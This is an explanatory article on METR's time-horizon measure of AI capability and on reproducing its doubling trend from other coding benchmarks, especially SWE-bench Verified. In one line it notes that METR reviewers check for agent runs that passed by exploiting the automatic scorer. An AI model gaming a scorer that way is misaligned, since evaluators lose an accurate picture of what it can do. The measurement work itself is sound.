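# Reproducing AI Time-Horizon Trends on Coding Benchmarks Built for Other Purposes

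## What a time horizon is and what a replication has to reproduce

The time horizon of an AI model is the working time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, and a larger share of shorter ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated it for models released since 2019 and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

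Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the trend with helping to set off campaigns to slow down AI by people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. But one organisation, METR, did nearly all the work behind the trend: it assembled the tasks, hired people to time them, ran the models, scored the runs and fitted the curves. Other researchers, and METR itself, have therefore tried to recover the same growth from coding benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) built for other purposes. They have chiefly used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of issues from open-source software projects. Judging whether these attempts succeed requires knowing what METR computed.

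### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to that decline:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p is the probability that the model completes it, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50% for any β.

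Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians who refitted METR's data, use base 2, so each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by β. This multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, or about 1.8 when β = 0.6.

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 40% of those that take them two hours. Its odds of failure are 1 to 4 (0.25) on the short tasks and 3 to 2 (1.5) on the long ones, a sixfold rise. Two hours is three doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by the cube root of 6, about 1.82, and β is the natural logarithm of 1.82, or 0.6. The time horizon is the task length at which the odds of failure reach 1. The odds must rise fourfold from 0.25 to reach 1, which takes 2.32 doublings, and 15 minutes doubled 2.32 times is 75 minutes.

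The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In the example it is 15 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and that ratio depends only on β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

METR scores every run as a success or a failure, using a threshold of human performance where a task has a continuous score, and then estimates h and β by logistic regression over all the tasks. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar problems, so that no one family dominates. Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions on held-out data, by 11 of their 12 measures, from a variant that gives all models the same β. METR had already tried that variant in a research note. Sharing β is attractive when data are limited, because it leaves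 only h to estimate for each model.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people; AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new estimates, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, and another set of two-hour tasks could easily have included more that GPT-5 would always fail.

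### The METR suite

The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper come from three sources. HCAST contributes 97 software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench contributes seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. Early models could do almost none of these, so METR wrote 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One SWAA task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

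METR measured most of the human times by paying baseliners, professionals with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It then took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The paper uses more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. METR's baseliners start a task without prior context, much as a new hire or freelance contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few issues from METR's own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers.

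In January 2026, METR revised the suite as TH1.1 (METR, 2026), expanding it to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The share of estimated times is therefore highest among the long tasks that now determine the strongest models' horizons, so a replication that relies on estimates is closer to METR's practice than it might seem, at least for those tasks. METR later marked horizon measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

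### The trend to reproduce

The growth rate comes from a second step, separate from the first. METR takes the frontier models, the strongest of their day, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against release date:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

With dates in days, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time. The first step estimates h without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it does not force the points in the second step to lie on a line.

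Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. On TH1.1, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in a little over 32 months, which is about one doubling every 150 days. METR's regression over all the frontier models since 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 131 days because it includes the models in between. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 still had a time horizon of only 3.6 minutes, so the best-fitting line starts below the first point and climbs more steeply.

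The paper's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times. The doubling time for 80% time horizons was nearly the same, at 204 days. For 2024 models alone it was 143 days, an early sign that the measured pace depends on the start date. This dependence was clear by January 2026, when METR had more models and two versions of the suite.

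| Models released | Doubling time, original suite (TH1) | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is partly built in. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and carried over their old estimates. The second row is more instructive. The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. The analysts were the same, most of the tasks were the same, and the models largely overlapped. METR's own explanation is that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A replication on wholly different tasks that lands within a fifth of METR's figure has therefore come as close as METR's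 own revision did. (All these numbers predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that restrains the fitted coefficients.)

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further revision, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, as part of a wider set of evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the earlier ones, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. It also gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which fits the TH1.1 rate since 2023, whereas the 2025 paper gave seven months. A replication can cause the same confusion unless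 it states the period it covers. A benchmark whose results begin in 2024 should be compared with the bottom row of the table rather than the top one.

### Form, growth rate and level

A replication can test three claims: that time horizons grow exponentially, that they double at a certain rate, and that a given model has a particular time horizon, such as two hours. It may support one of these claims but not another.

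Exponential form is the easiest of these to confirm but the least informative over a short period. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth (hyperbolic growth accelerates towards infinity at a finite date) for models from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. This was a real test because the data covered six years and horizons from seconds to an hour or more. Eighteen months of benchmark scores would be too short a test, because almost any smooth rise looks straight on a logarithmic scale over that period. Even METR's trend is not perfectly straight on that scale. The doubling time is shorter when the fit starts in a later year, and Kwa and colleagues found o3 above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

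The growth rate of time horizons is more robust than their level. If every human time in a suite is too high by a factor of three, every time horizon is too high by the same factor, which shifts the line through their logarithms upward without changing its slope. An unusually easy batch of tasks similarly raises the horizons of all models together, which is why Kwa and colleagues express more confidence in the slope than in any single model's figure.

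METR treats each human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the trend with the uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons changed much more. Accounting for the baseliners' failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

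An error that changes with task length can distort the growth rate. If recorded times were right for 16-hour tasks but four times too short for one-minute tasks, with the error shrinking steadily in between, the true range of ten doublings would be recorded as twelve. Progress would look a fifth faster than it was, and a true doubling time of 207 days would be measured as about 173 days. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks in METR's own data, but could not test this. If they did, the long tasks would look too short and METR's doubling time would be too long.

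Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion using item response theory, a statistical method that infers how hard each task is for models from which models solve it. On METR's tasks, this difficulty rises with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and has a TH1.1 time horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore come from METR's tasks rather than from the models, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. On another benchmark, difficulty could level off over a different range of human times, or not at all.

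By contrast, there is little reason to expect levels to match across suites. If one benchmark's times are for maintainers and another's are for contractors, we would expect a gap of 5 to 18 times, based on METR's own comparison. That gap matters for predicting when models will reach a given time horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, a fivefold difference amounts to ten months of progress, and an eighteenfold difference to a year and a half.

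### How independent a replication is

A replication that agrees with METR's trend is stronger evidence for it when the two measurements have less in common. The replication can differ in its tasks, the source of its human completion times, how it scores success, which models it includes and who does the analysis. Most attempts differ in only some of these ways.

Nguyen and Fithian, like ErnestScribbler, independently reanalyzed METR's data. Such reanalyses can catch a bad fit or an overconfident interval, but their results still depend on any peculiarities of METR's tasks. TH1.1 changed part of the suite (73 of its 228 tasks were new), but the analysts were the same. Kwa and colleagues' check against SWE-bench Verified went further by using outside tasks and outside time estimates, though METR still ran the check itself.

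The choice of models can affect the trend and deserves more attention than it gets. METR skips some releases and does not claim a complete record. It re-estimated 14 of 33 models for TH1.1, and the 2025 paper's trend for 2024 and 2025 rests on only seven frontier models, so adding one could change its slope. A replicator who collects scores published by developers will have a different set of models and often a different scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. This makes the replication somewhat independent, but it also introduces differences unrelated to the tasks.

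Outside benchmarks tend to resemble METR's suite most in how they are scored. METR's tasks have automatic scorers, and its reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer. Coding benchmarks also usually use a program to score answers. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. Two suites with automatic scorers could therefore agree closely on the doubling time and both overstate the length of work that a model can finish to a person's satisfaction.

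## Choosing a benchmark that can yield a time horizon

Most coding benchmarks report one number for each model, the share of tasks it solved. Estimating a time horizon also requires knowing how long the tasks take people, and the benchmark must meet four conditions. Tasks that take people longer must be harder for models, and the human times must span several doublings. Results must be public for individual tasks, or at least for groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Models released over a year or more must have attempted the same tasks under similar conditions. Replicators should check all four conditions before fitting a trend, because a benchmark that fails one may still produce a smooth curve.

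### Whether longer tasks are harder

How long a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on his experience reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. He notes that a language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But an interactive text interface that people find easy can stall the model completely.

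*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a discussion of task design by Terminal-Bench contributors, observes that some tasks are just many tasks joined together, which is another way a task can be long. If a model completes 90% of a certain kind of one-hour job and its failures are independent, it will complete a ten-hour task made of ten such jobs only about 35% of the time. Longer tasks would then be harder, as a time horizon requires, but the horizon would mostly reflect how reliably the model does one-hour work.

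METR checks this condition with the slope β. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, science and computer use. Where scores were available for individual tasks or difficulty groups, METR fitted both h and β for each model. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models on it had a β below 0.25.

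At β = 0.25, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28, compared with 1.82 at the METR suite's average of about 0.6. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks if the slope is 0.6, but reaches that rate only on tasks of about 77 seconds if the slope is 0.25. A shallow slope also magnifies the effect of scoring errors on the estimated horizon. If lenient tests raise the model's success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 55%, the estimate grows by about 26% at a slope of 0.6 and by about 75% at 0.25. Nothing changes abruptly at 0.25, so the cut-off is a judgement about how shallow a slope is acceptable for estimating a trend.

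Because the rule depends on the majority of models, a benchmark can pass it and still give misleading results for the strongest ones. On GPQA Diamond (science questions), human time appeared to predict difficulty well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR therefore also dropped individual results with slopes below 0.25. On its own suite and on LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), the slope stayed about the same from weak models to strong ones. Checking each model's slope matters as much as the majority rule because the strongest models determine where the trend line ends.

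### LiveCodeBench and SWE-Lancer

LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. Thomas Kwa of METR gave these groups median times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on his own interview practice on LeetCode, a site for programming puzzles. Within each group, he let times vary from half to twice the median.

With those times, success falls much more steeply on LiveCodeBench than on the METR suite as human time increases. For the slopes to match, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times. METR considers that unlikely and suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. The gap between 40 and five implies a LiveCodeBench slope of about 1.4, which means that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by roughly four.

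LiveCodeBench therefore passes the screen easily, but the result is weaker evidence about human time than it seems. Kwa gave every problem in a group the same typical time, so the fit mainly shows that the labels easy, medium and hard predict what models solve. He estimated those times, and the measured growth rate depends on them. If hard problems really took ten times as long as easy ones, the slope and the doubling time would both be about 30% lower. METR put the doubling time for software and reasoning benchmarks within a range of two to six months.

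SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR found no significant relation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1, even though price seems like a natural substitute for working time, since larger jobs should cost more. The result surprised METR's analysts because SWE-Lancer seems to test much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. They advised against computing a "task value horizon" and suggested tracking either the share of the available money that a model earns or its plain average score.

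The finding rules out price as a stand-in for length, at least on this evidence from one model. Length may still be related to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, because METR compared success with prices rather than working times, and prices could also reflect a client's budget and urgency. Random variation from such factors flattens the measured slope. If this variation has the same variance as the true working times (on a logarithmic scale), a true slope of 0.6 will be measured as roughly 0.3. If its variance is twice as large, the measured slope will be 0.2 and the benchmark will fail METR's screen, even if its tasks are suitable. Timing people on a few dozen SWE-Lancer jobs would help show whether the problem lies in the prices or the tasks.

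Video length failed in a similar way. On the Video-MME benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take the middle of each range and ignore lucky guesses, the slope is only about 0.14. Video length is a poor measure of human time because viewers can skip through a video. But METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which records how much footage each question requires, and its success rate still fell by only 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that footage, with a confidence interval that included zero. METR suggests that this is because more footage doesn't mean more steps of reasoning. The same could be true of lines of code or the number of files in a project, so a replicator who uses either in place of human time needs to check its slope too.

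### Range, detail and comparable runs

A narrow range of task lengths makes the slope, β, hard to measure. A model with a true slope of 0.6 that attempts 50 tasks at its time horizon and 50 that are four times longer should solve about 50% of the first group and 23% of the second. The 95% confidence interval for β would run from about 0.17 to 1.03, so the replicator couldn't tell whether the benchmark passes METR's screen. If the task lengths in the two groups instead differed by a factor of 16, centred on the horizon, the same number of tasks would narrow the interval to between 0.37 and 0.83.

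The range of task lengths also limits how long a benchmark remains useful. Kwa's times for LiveCodeBench run from 4 to 80 minutes, a little over four doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the frontier crosses that range in about 17 months. Estimates for models outside a benchmark's range are extrapolations, so METR calculated doubling times only from the period when the frontier was passing through nearly all of the benchmark's task lengths.

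Detailed results are necessary because one overall score cannot determine both h and β. A model might score 50% because it solves nearly all the short tasks and few of the long ones, or because it solves about half of each. METR has to assume a value for the slope β when only an overall score is available, but scores for three difficulty groups are enough to estimate it.

It is harder to get comparable results from models of different dates. Public leaderboards often omit strong older models, and progress looks faster than it was if those models are missing. The earliest model in METR's LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest in its family, and METR thinks Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better.

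Benchmarks also change. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and that the score of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1% as a result. Version 4.0 changed the limits on time, processors and memory and dropped tasks that models had saturated. These changes help the benchmark distinguish between current models, but a trend that combined scores from different versions would partly reflect the revisions.

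Scaffolds are another difference. In a comment on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher confirmed that METR had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. That may not hold for much longer tasks. On a newer benchmark, SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another.

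### The long coding benchmarks of 2026

Several new benchmarks have tasks far longer than most of METR's. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat service Slack. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. The tasks in *RoadmapBench* (2026) come from real version upgrades of open-source software.

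| Benchmark | Tasks | Human times | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Expert estimates, 40 to 400 hours | Nine, all from 2026 |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs, in up to six languages | Rough estimates, up to months | Models from 2025 and 2026 |
| RoadmapBench | 115 | "Months" for a version upgrade in general | Thirteen frontier models |

SWE-Marathon cannot yet give a trend. Its task times span only 3.3 doublings and are estimates from the people who proposed the tasks. Desai and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold five times on each of the 20 tasks, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. For a score of 25%, treating a combination's 100 attempts as independent gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, the standard error is nearly 10 points, because repeated attempts add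 no information beyond the 20 tasks.

Running older models on SWE-Marathon would be of limited help because they would rarely succeed. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour time horizon would complete about 4% of 40-hour tasks and 0.6% of 400-hour tasks. A hundred attempts would produce one or two successes, too few to estimate its horizon. Desai and colleagues put the cost of a single attempt at up to hundreds of dollars and that of a full sweep at tens of thousands. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports a cost of $11,354 for a single run through LoopsBench, another long benchmark.

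MirrorCode comes closer to yielding a time horizon because it includes easier tasks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model tested could reliably rebuild small programs, but none could rebuild the largest. Claude Opus 4.7 led at 56%, and Epoch AI says the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. These scores at least put two generations of models on the same scale.

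MirrorCode's main weakness is its estimates of how long the programs would take a human. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates weeks to months for the hardest programs. For gotree, a toolkit for biologists, Epoch AI estimates 2 to 17 weeks, a range of about three doublings. At METR's rate since 2023 of one doubling every 131 days, that range equals more than a year of progress.

Code size is a doubtful substitute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, lists a program that selects and reorders columns of data at 87,000 lines, and pkl, an entire configuration language, at 61,000. According to the benchmark's release, which he quotes, Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl. That fits The Decoder's account only if pkl isn't among the programs classed as large, or if the rebuilt version fell short of a perfect score. A replicator would need per-program results to settle this.

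MirrorCode's public leaderboard is less suitable for a trend than the original results. It omits the small programs and raises the budget for medium-sized ones from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens per attempt, and Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. As with Terminal-Bench 4.0, a replicator needs the omitted easy tasks to measure older models. METR had hoped to use MirrorCode to extend its own suite, but the researcher who commented on LessWrong wrote that its tasks were less representative of those already in the suite, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during development.

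RoadmapBench has 115 tasks, and its scores are well spread, from 5.2% to 39.1%. But a general statement that version upgrades take months is not enough to rank the tasks by length. Someone would have to estimate how long each task takes and then check whether models do worse on the longer ones.

WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* covers models from GPT-4 in 2023 to those of late 2025, but it uses language models' predictions of how long the tasks would take people, because timing people was too expensive. SWE-bench Verified has much shorter tasks than the 2026 benchmarks, but engineers estimated how long each would take to fix, and Epoch AI has run many models on it under standard conditions.

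## The SWE-bench Verified replication, step by step

Kwa and colleagues tested their trend on SWE-bench Verified in the same paper that introduced time horizons. Horizons on this benchmark also grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too short for the easiest tasks, which would make progress look faster than it was. Their direct evidence comes from timing people on only six tasks, but the success rates of later models also support this explanation.

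### The tasks and their time estimates

Each task comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that an open-source Python project has already resolved. A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code so that it passes tests the model does not see. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. The others passed both before and after, and check that the edit hasn't broken something else.

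To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, which draws on 12 projects (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them thought that the issue was too vague, that the tests might reject correct solutions, or that the task had another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. From those left, OpenAI kept as many tasks rated as taking over an hour as it could, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

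The screening removed long tasks far more often than short ones. Developers rated about 22% of the 1,699 tasks (roughly 377) at more than an hour, and only 45 of those, or 12%, are in the final benchmark. About 37% of the shorter tasks passed. The long tasks that remain are therefore unusually well specified, and models may find them easier than ordinary issues of the same length. If so, the benchmark overstates the abilities of strong models more than those of weak models, because weak models fail most long tasks either way.

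The developers who screened the tasks also estimated how long each would take, choosing one of four time buckets. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they estimated the time an experienced engineer who had already had "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase" would need to understand the issue, arrive at a solution and write the code. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the number of tasks in each bucket on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page. (OpenAI's announcement counts 196 tasks in the shortest bucket, while Vals AI counts 194.) Brand and Denain's (2025) analysis for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, adds the average number of lines that the original fixes changed.

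| Time bucket | OpenAI's example | Tasks | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 194 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that takes a bit of thought | 261 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that takes substantial research | 3 | Over 100, in OpenAI's example |

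Several details of the question encourage low estimates. The estimates exclude those few hours the engineer first spends in the codebase. The developers had just studied the original fix and its tests, so they already knew where the solution lay. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, OpenAI told them to assume that someone had clarified what the solution should do. The estimates also assume that the engineer finds a solution, although OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail on some of the tasks.

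### From time buckets to horizons

For this check, Kwa and colleagues used existing task-by-task results from the official SWE-bench repository instead of running the models themselves. The results covered six of the 11 models in their main analysis. The submissions used different scaffolds, which can change a model's score a great deal. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-Agent and 33.2% with Agentless. At a slope of 0.6, that difference about doubles GPT-4o's time horizon.

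The next step was to give every task a single time. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each bucket's limits, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

- 15 minutes to 1 hour: √(15 × 60) = 30 minutes
- 1 to 4 hours: √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes
- over 4 hours, with an assumed upper limit of 16 hours: √(240 × 960) = 480 minutes

The assumed 16 hours makes no practical difference, because only three tasks are in that bucket. The assumption for the shortest bucket matters more. That bucket has no lower limit, and the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues assigned to it corresponds to a limit of one minute, since √(1 × 15) is 3.9. The developers' answers provide no basis for choosing one minute over five, and a five-minute limit would have given 8.7 minutes instead. The distance from the shortest bucket to the 1–4 hour bucket would then be 3.8 doublings rather than 4.9. If the whole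 scale shrank in that proportion, the 70-day doubling time would become about 91 days.

Kwa and colleagues applied METR's usual weighting against large task families by treating each repository as one family and dividing each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A repository with 225 tasks therefore gets a total weight of 15, and one with nine tasks gets a total weight of 3. The adjustment is needed because, as Brand and Denain point out, nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from the web framework Django, and over 80% come from the five largest repositories.

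The rest of the procedure, from fitting each model's horizon to fitting the trend, was the same as on METR's suite.

### Two growth rates from the same models

The paper lists both horizons for each of the six models. The ratio in the last column is the horizon on METR's suite divided by the horizon on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Released | METR suite (minutes) | SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
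|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.56 | 1.18 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.42 | 0.83 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.17 | 5.96 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.22 | 5.91 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 28.98 | 16.88 | 1.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.21 | 51.21 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's o1 came out 395 days after GPT-4 1106. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon grew 43-fold between them, from 1.18 to 51.21 minutes. That is 5.4 doublings, or one every 73 days. On METR's suite, it grew from 8.56 to 39.21 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings, or one every 180 days.

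A line fitted through all six models gives a doubling time of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, matching the paper, and 155 days on METR's suite. The paper's figure for METR's suite, 143 days, comes from a slightly different set of models, so the choice of models accounts for very little of the gap between the two benchmarks.

However, six models are a small sample. Leaving out one model at a time moves the SWE-bench doubling time between 54 and 81 days. The usual 95% confidence interval from the fit is 45 to 151 days, so the SWE-bench result alone does not quite rule out METR's 143 days. Comparing each model's horizons on the two suites is more informative, because some of the scatter is common to both. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, falls below the trend line on both suites. In this comparison, the difference in growth rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02).

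The two earliest models have horizons more than seven times longer on METR's suite than on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1's horizon is somewhat longer on SWE-bench Verified. The ratio of the METR horizon to the SWE-bench horizon therefore falls steeply, as it would if the SWE-bench times were too short for easy tasks and about right for hard ones. If all the times were too short by the same factor, the ratio would be the same for every model.

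Part of the steep climb rests on extrapolation, because the horizons of GPT-4 1106 and Claude 3 Opus are below 3.9 minutes, the shortest task time. But the difference between the suites doesn't depend on those two models. From the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, whose horizons are both well inside the range of task times, the horizon doubled every 54 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 152 days on METR's suite. The data are also thin at the top of the range, where only 45 tasks have times longer than o1's horizon of 51 minutes.

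METR returned to SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, using Epoch AI's standardized runs, which remove the differences between scaffolds but don't include o1 or o3. It kept the developers' time estimates, so any bias in them carried over to the new analysis.

### Timing people on six tasks

To check the estimates, Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt six of the benchmark's tasks. Four, chosen at random from the bucket for fixes under 15 minutes, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes used in the analysis. The other two, from the 1–4 hour bucket, took between two and three hours. They averaged 131.6 minutes, only 10% above the assigned 120.

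These timings bring the two buckets much closer together. With the assigned times, the distance from 3.9 to 120 minutes is 4.9 doublings. With the measured times, the distance from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes is exactly two doublings. Suppose that the whole logarithmic scale shrinks in this proportion, so that 4.9 doublings of estimated time correspond to two doublings of measured time. The doubling time then stretches to match:

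70 days × 4.9 / 2 ≈ 170 days

The same correction can be applied to a single horizon h, in minutes:

corrected h = 32.9 × (h / 3.9)^0.40

The correction raises GPT-4 1106's horizon from 1.18 to about 20 minutes and o1's from 51 to about 93 minutes. The growth between the two models is now 2.2 doublings, the same as on METR's suite, but both corrected horizons are still about 2.4 times as long as the ones METR measured on its own tasks.

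This calculation is only illustrative because it rests on six tasks, and it should not replace the 70-day figure. The four timings in the shortest bucket were 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about 6 minutes to three hours. If the average were 6 minutes, the corrected doubling time would be only 78 days. But even 6 minutes is longer than 3.9 minutes, so the timings support the direction of the correction better than its size. Brand and Denain also consider the sample, about 1% of the benchmark, too small for strong conclusions.

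The form of the correction is also uncertain. People new to a codebase might instead need a fixed amount of extra time, whatever the task. Adding 29 minutes would turn 3.9 minutes into 32.9 and 120 into 149, which is fairly close to the measured 131.6. The middle bucket would move from 30 to 59 minutes. If each model's horizon kept its relative place among the buckets, growth from GPT-4 1106 to o1 would be about 1.85 doublings, or one about every 210 days, which is slower than on METR's suite.

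Nobody timed a task in that middle bucket, although it holds more than half of the benchmark. If times there vary as much as they did among the four short tasks, a replicator would need to time about 35 tasks to reduce the standard error of the bucket's average to 20%. At around an hour each, this would take one engineer roughly a week, and it would reduce uncertainty about the doubling time more than adding another model to the fit.

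Brand and Denain also object that METR does not specify how familiar its engineers were with the repositories. The paper's note on the timings does describe them as lacking context, which affects what the check can show. The developers estimated times for someone who already knew the codebase a little, while the baseliners had to find their way around it. A fix could take the first person four minutes and the second 33 without either number being wrong, because the two suites would differ in how much time they include for learning the codebase.

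### Evidence from later models

Success rates offer a second way to check the shortest bucket, without timing anyone. Vals AI ran 88 combinations of model and scaffold on the benchmark, mostly with the same minimal scaffold, and published the share of tasks each solved in every bucket. If success declines at a constant slope, as METR's method assumes, those shares indicate how far apart the buckets should be.

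GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of those between one and four hours. Its odds of failure rose 5.3-fold from the middle bucket to the long one, which is two doublings of task length (30 to 120 minutes), or 2.3-fold per doubling. The odds rose only 2.8-fold from the short bucket to the middle one, which takes 1.25 doublings at the same rate. The short bucket would then sit 1.25 doublings below 30 minutes, at about 12.6 minutes rather than 3.9 minutes.

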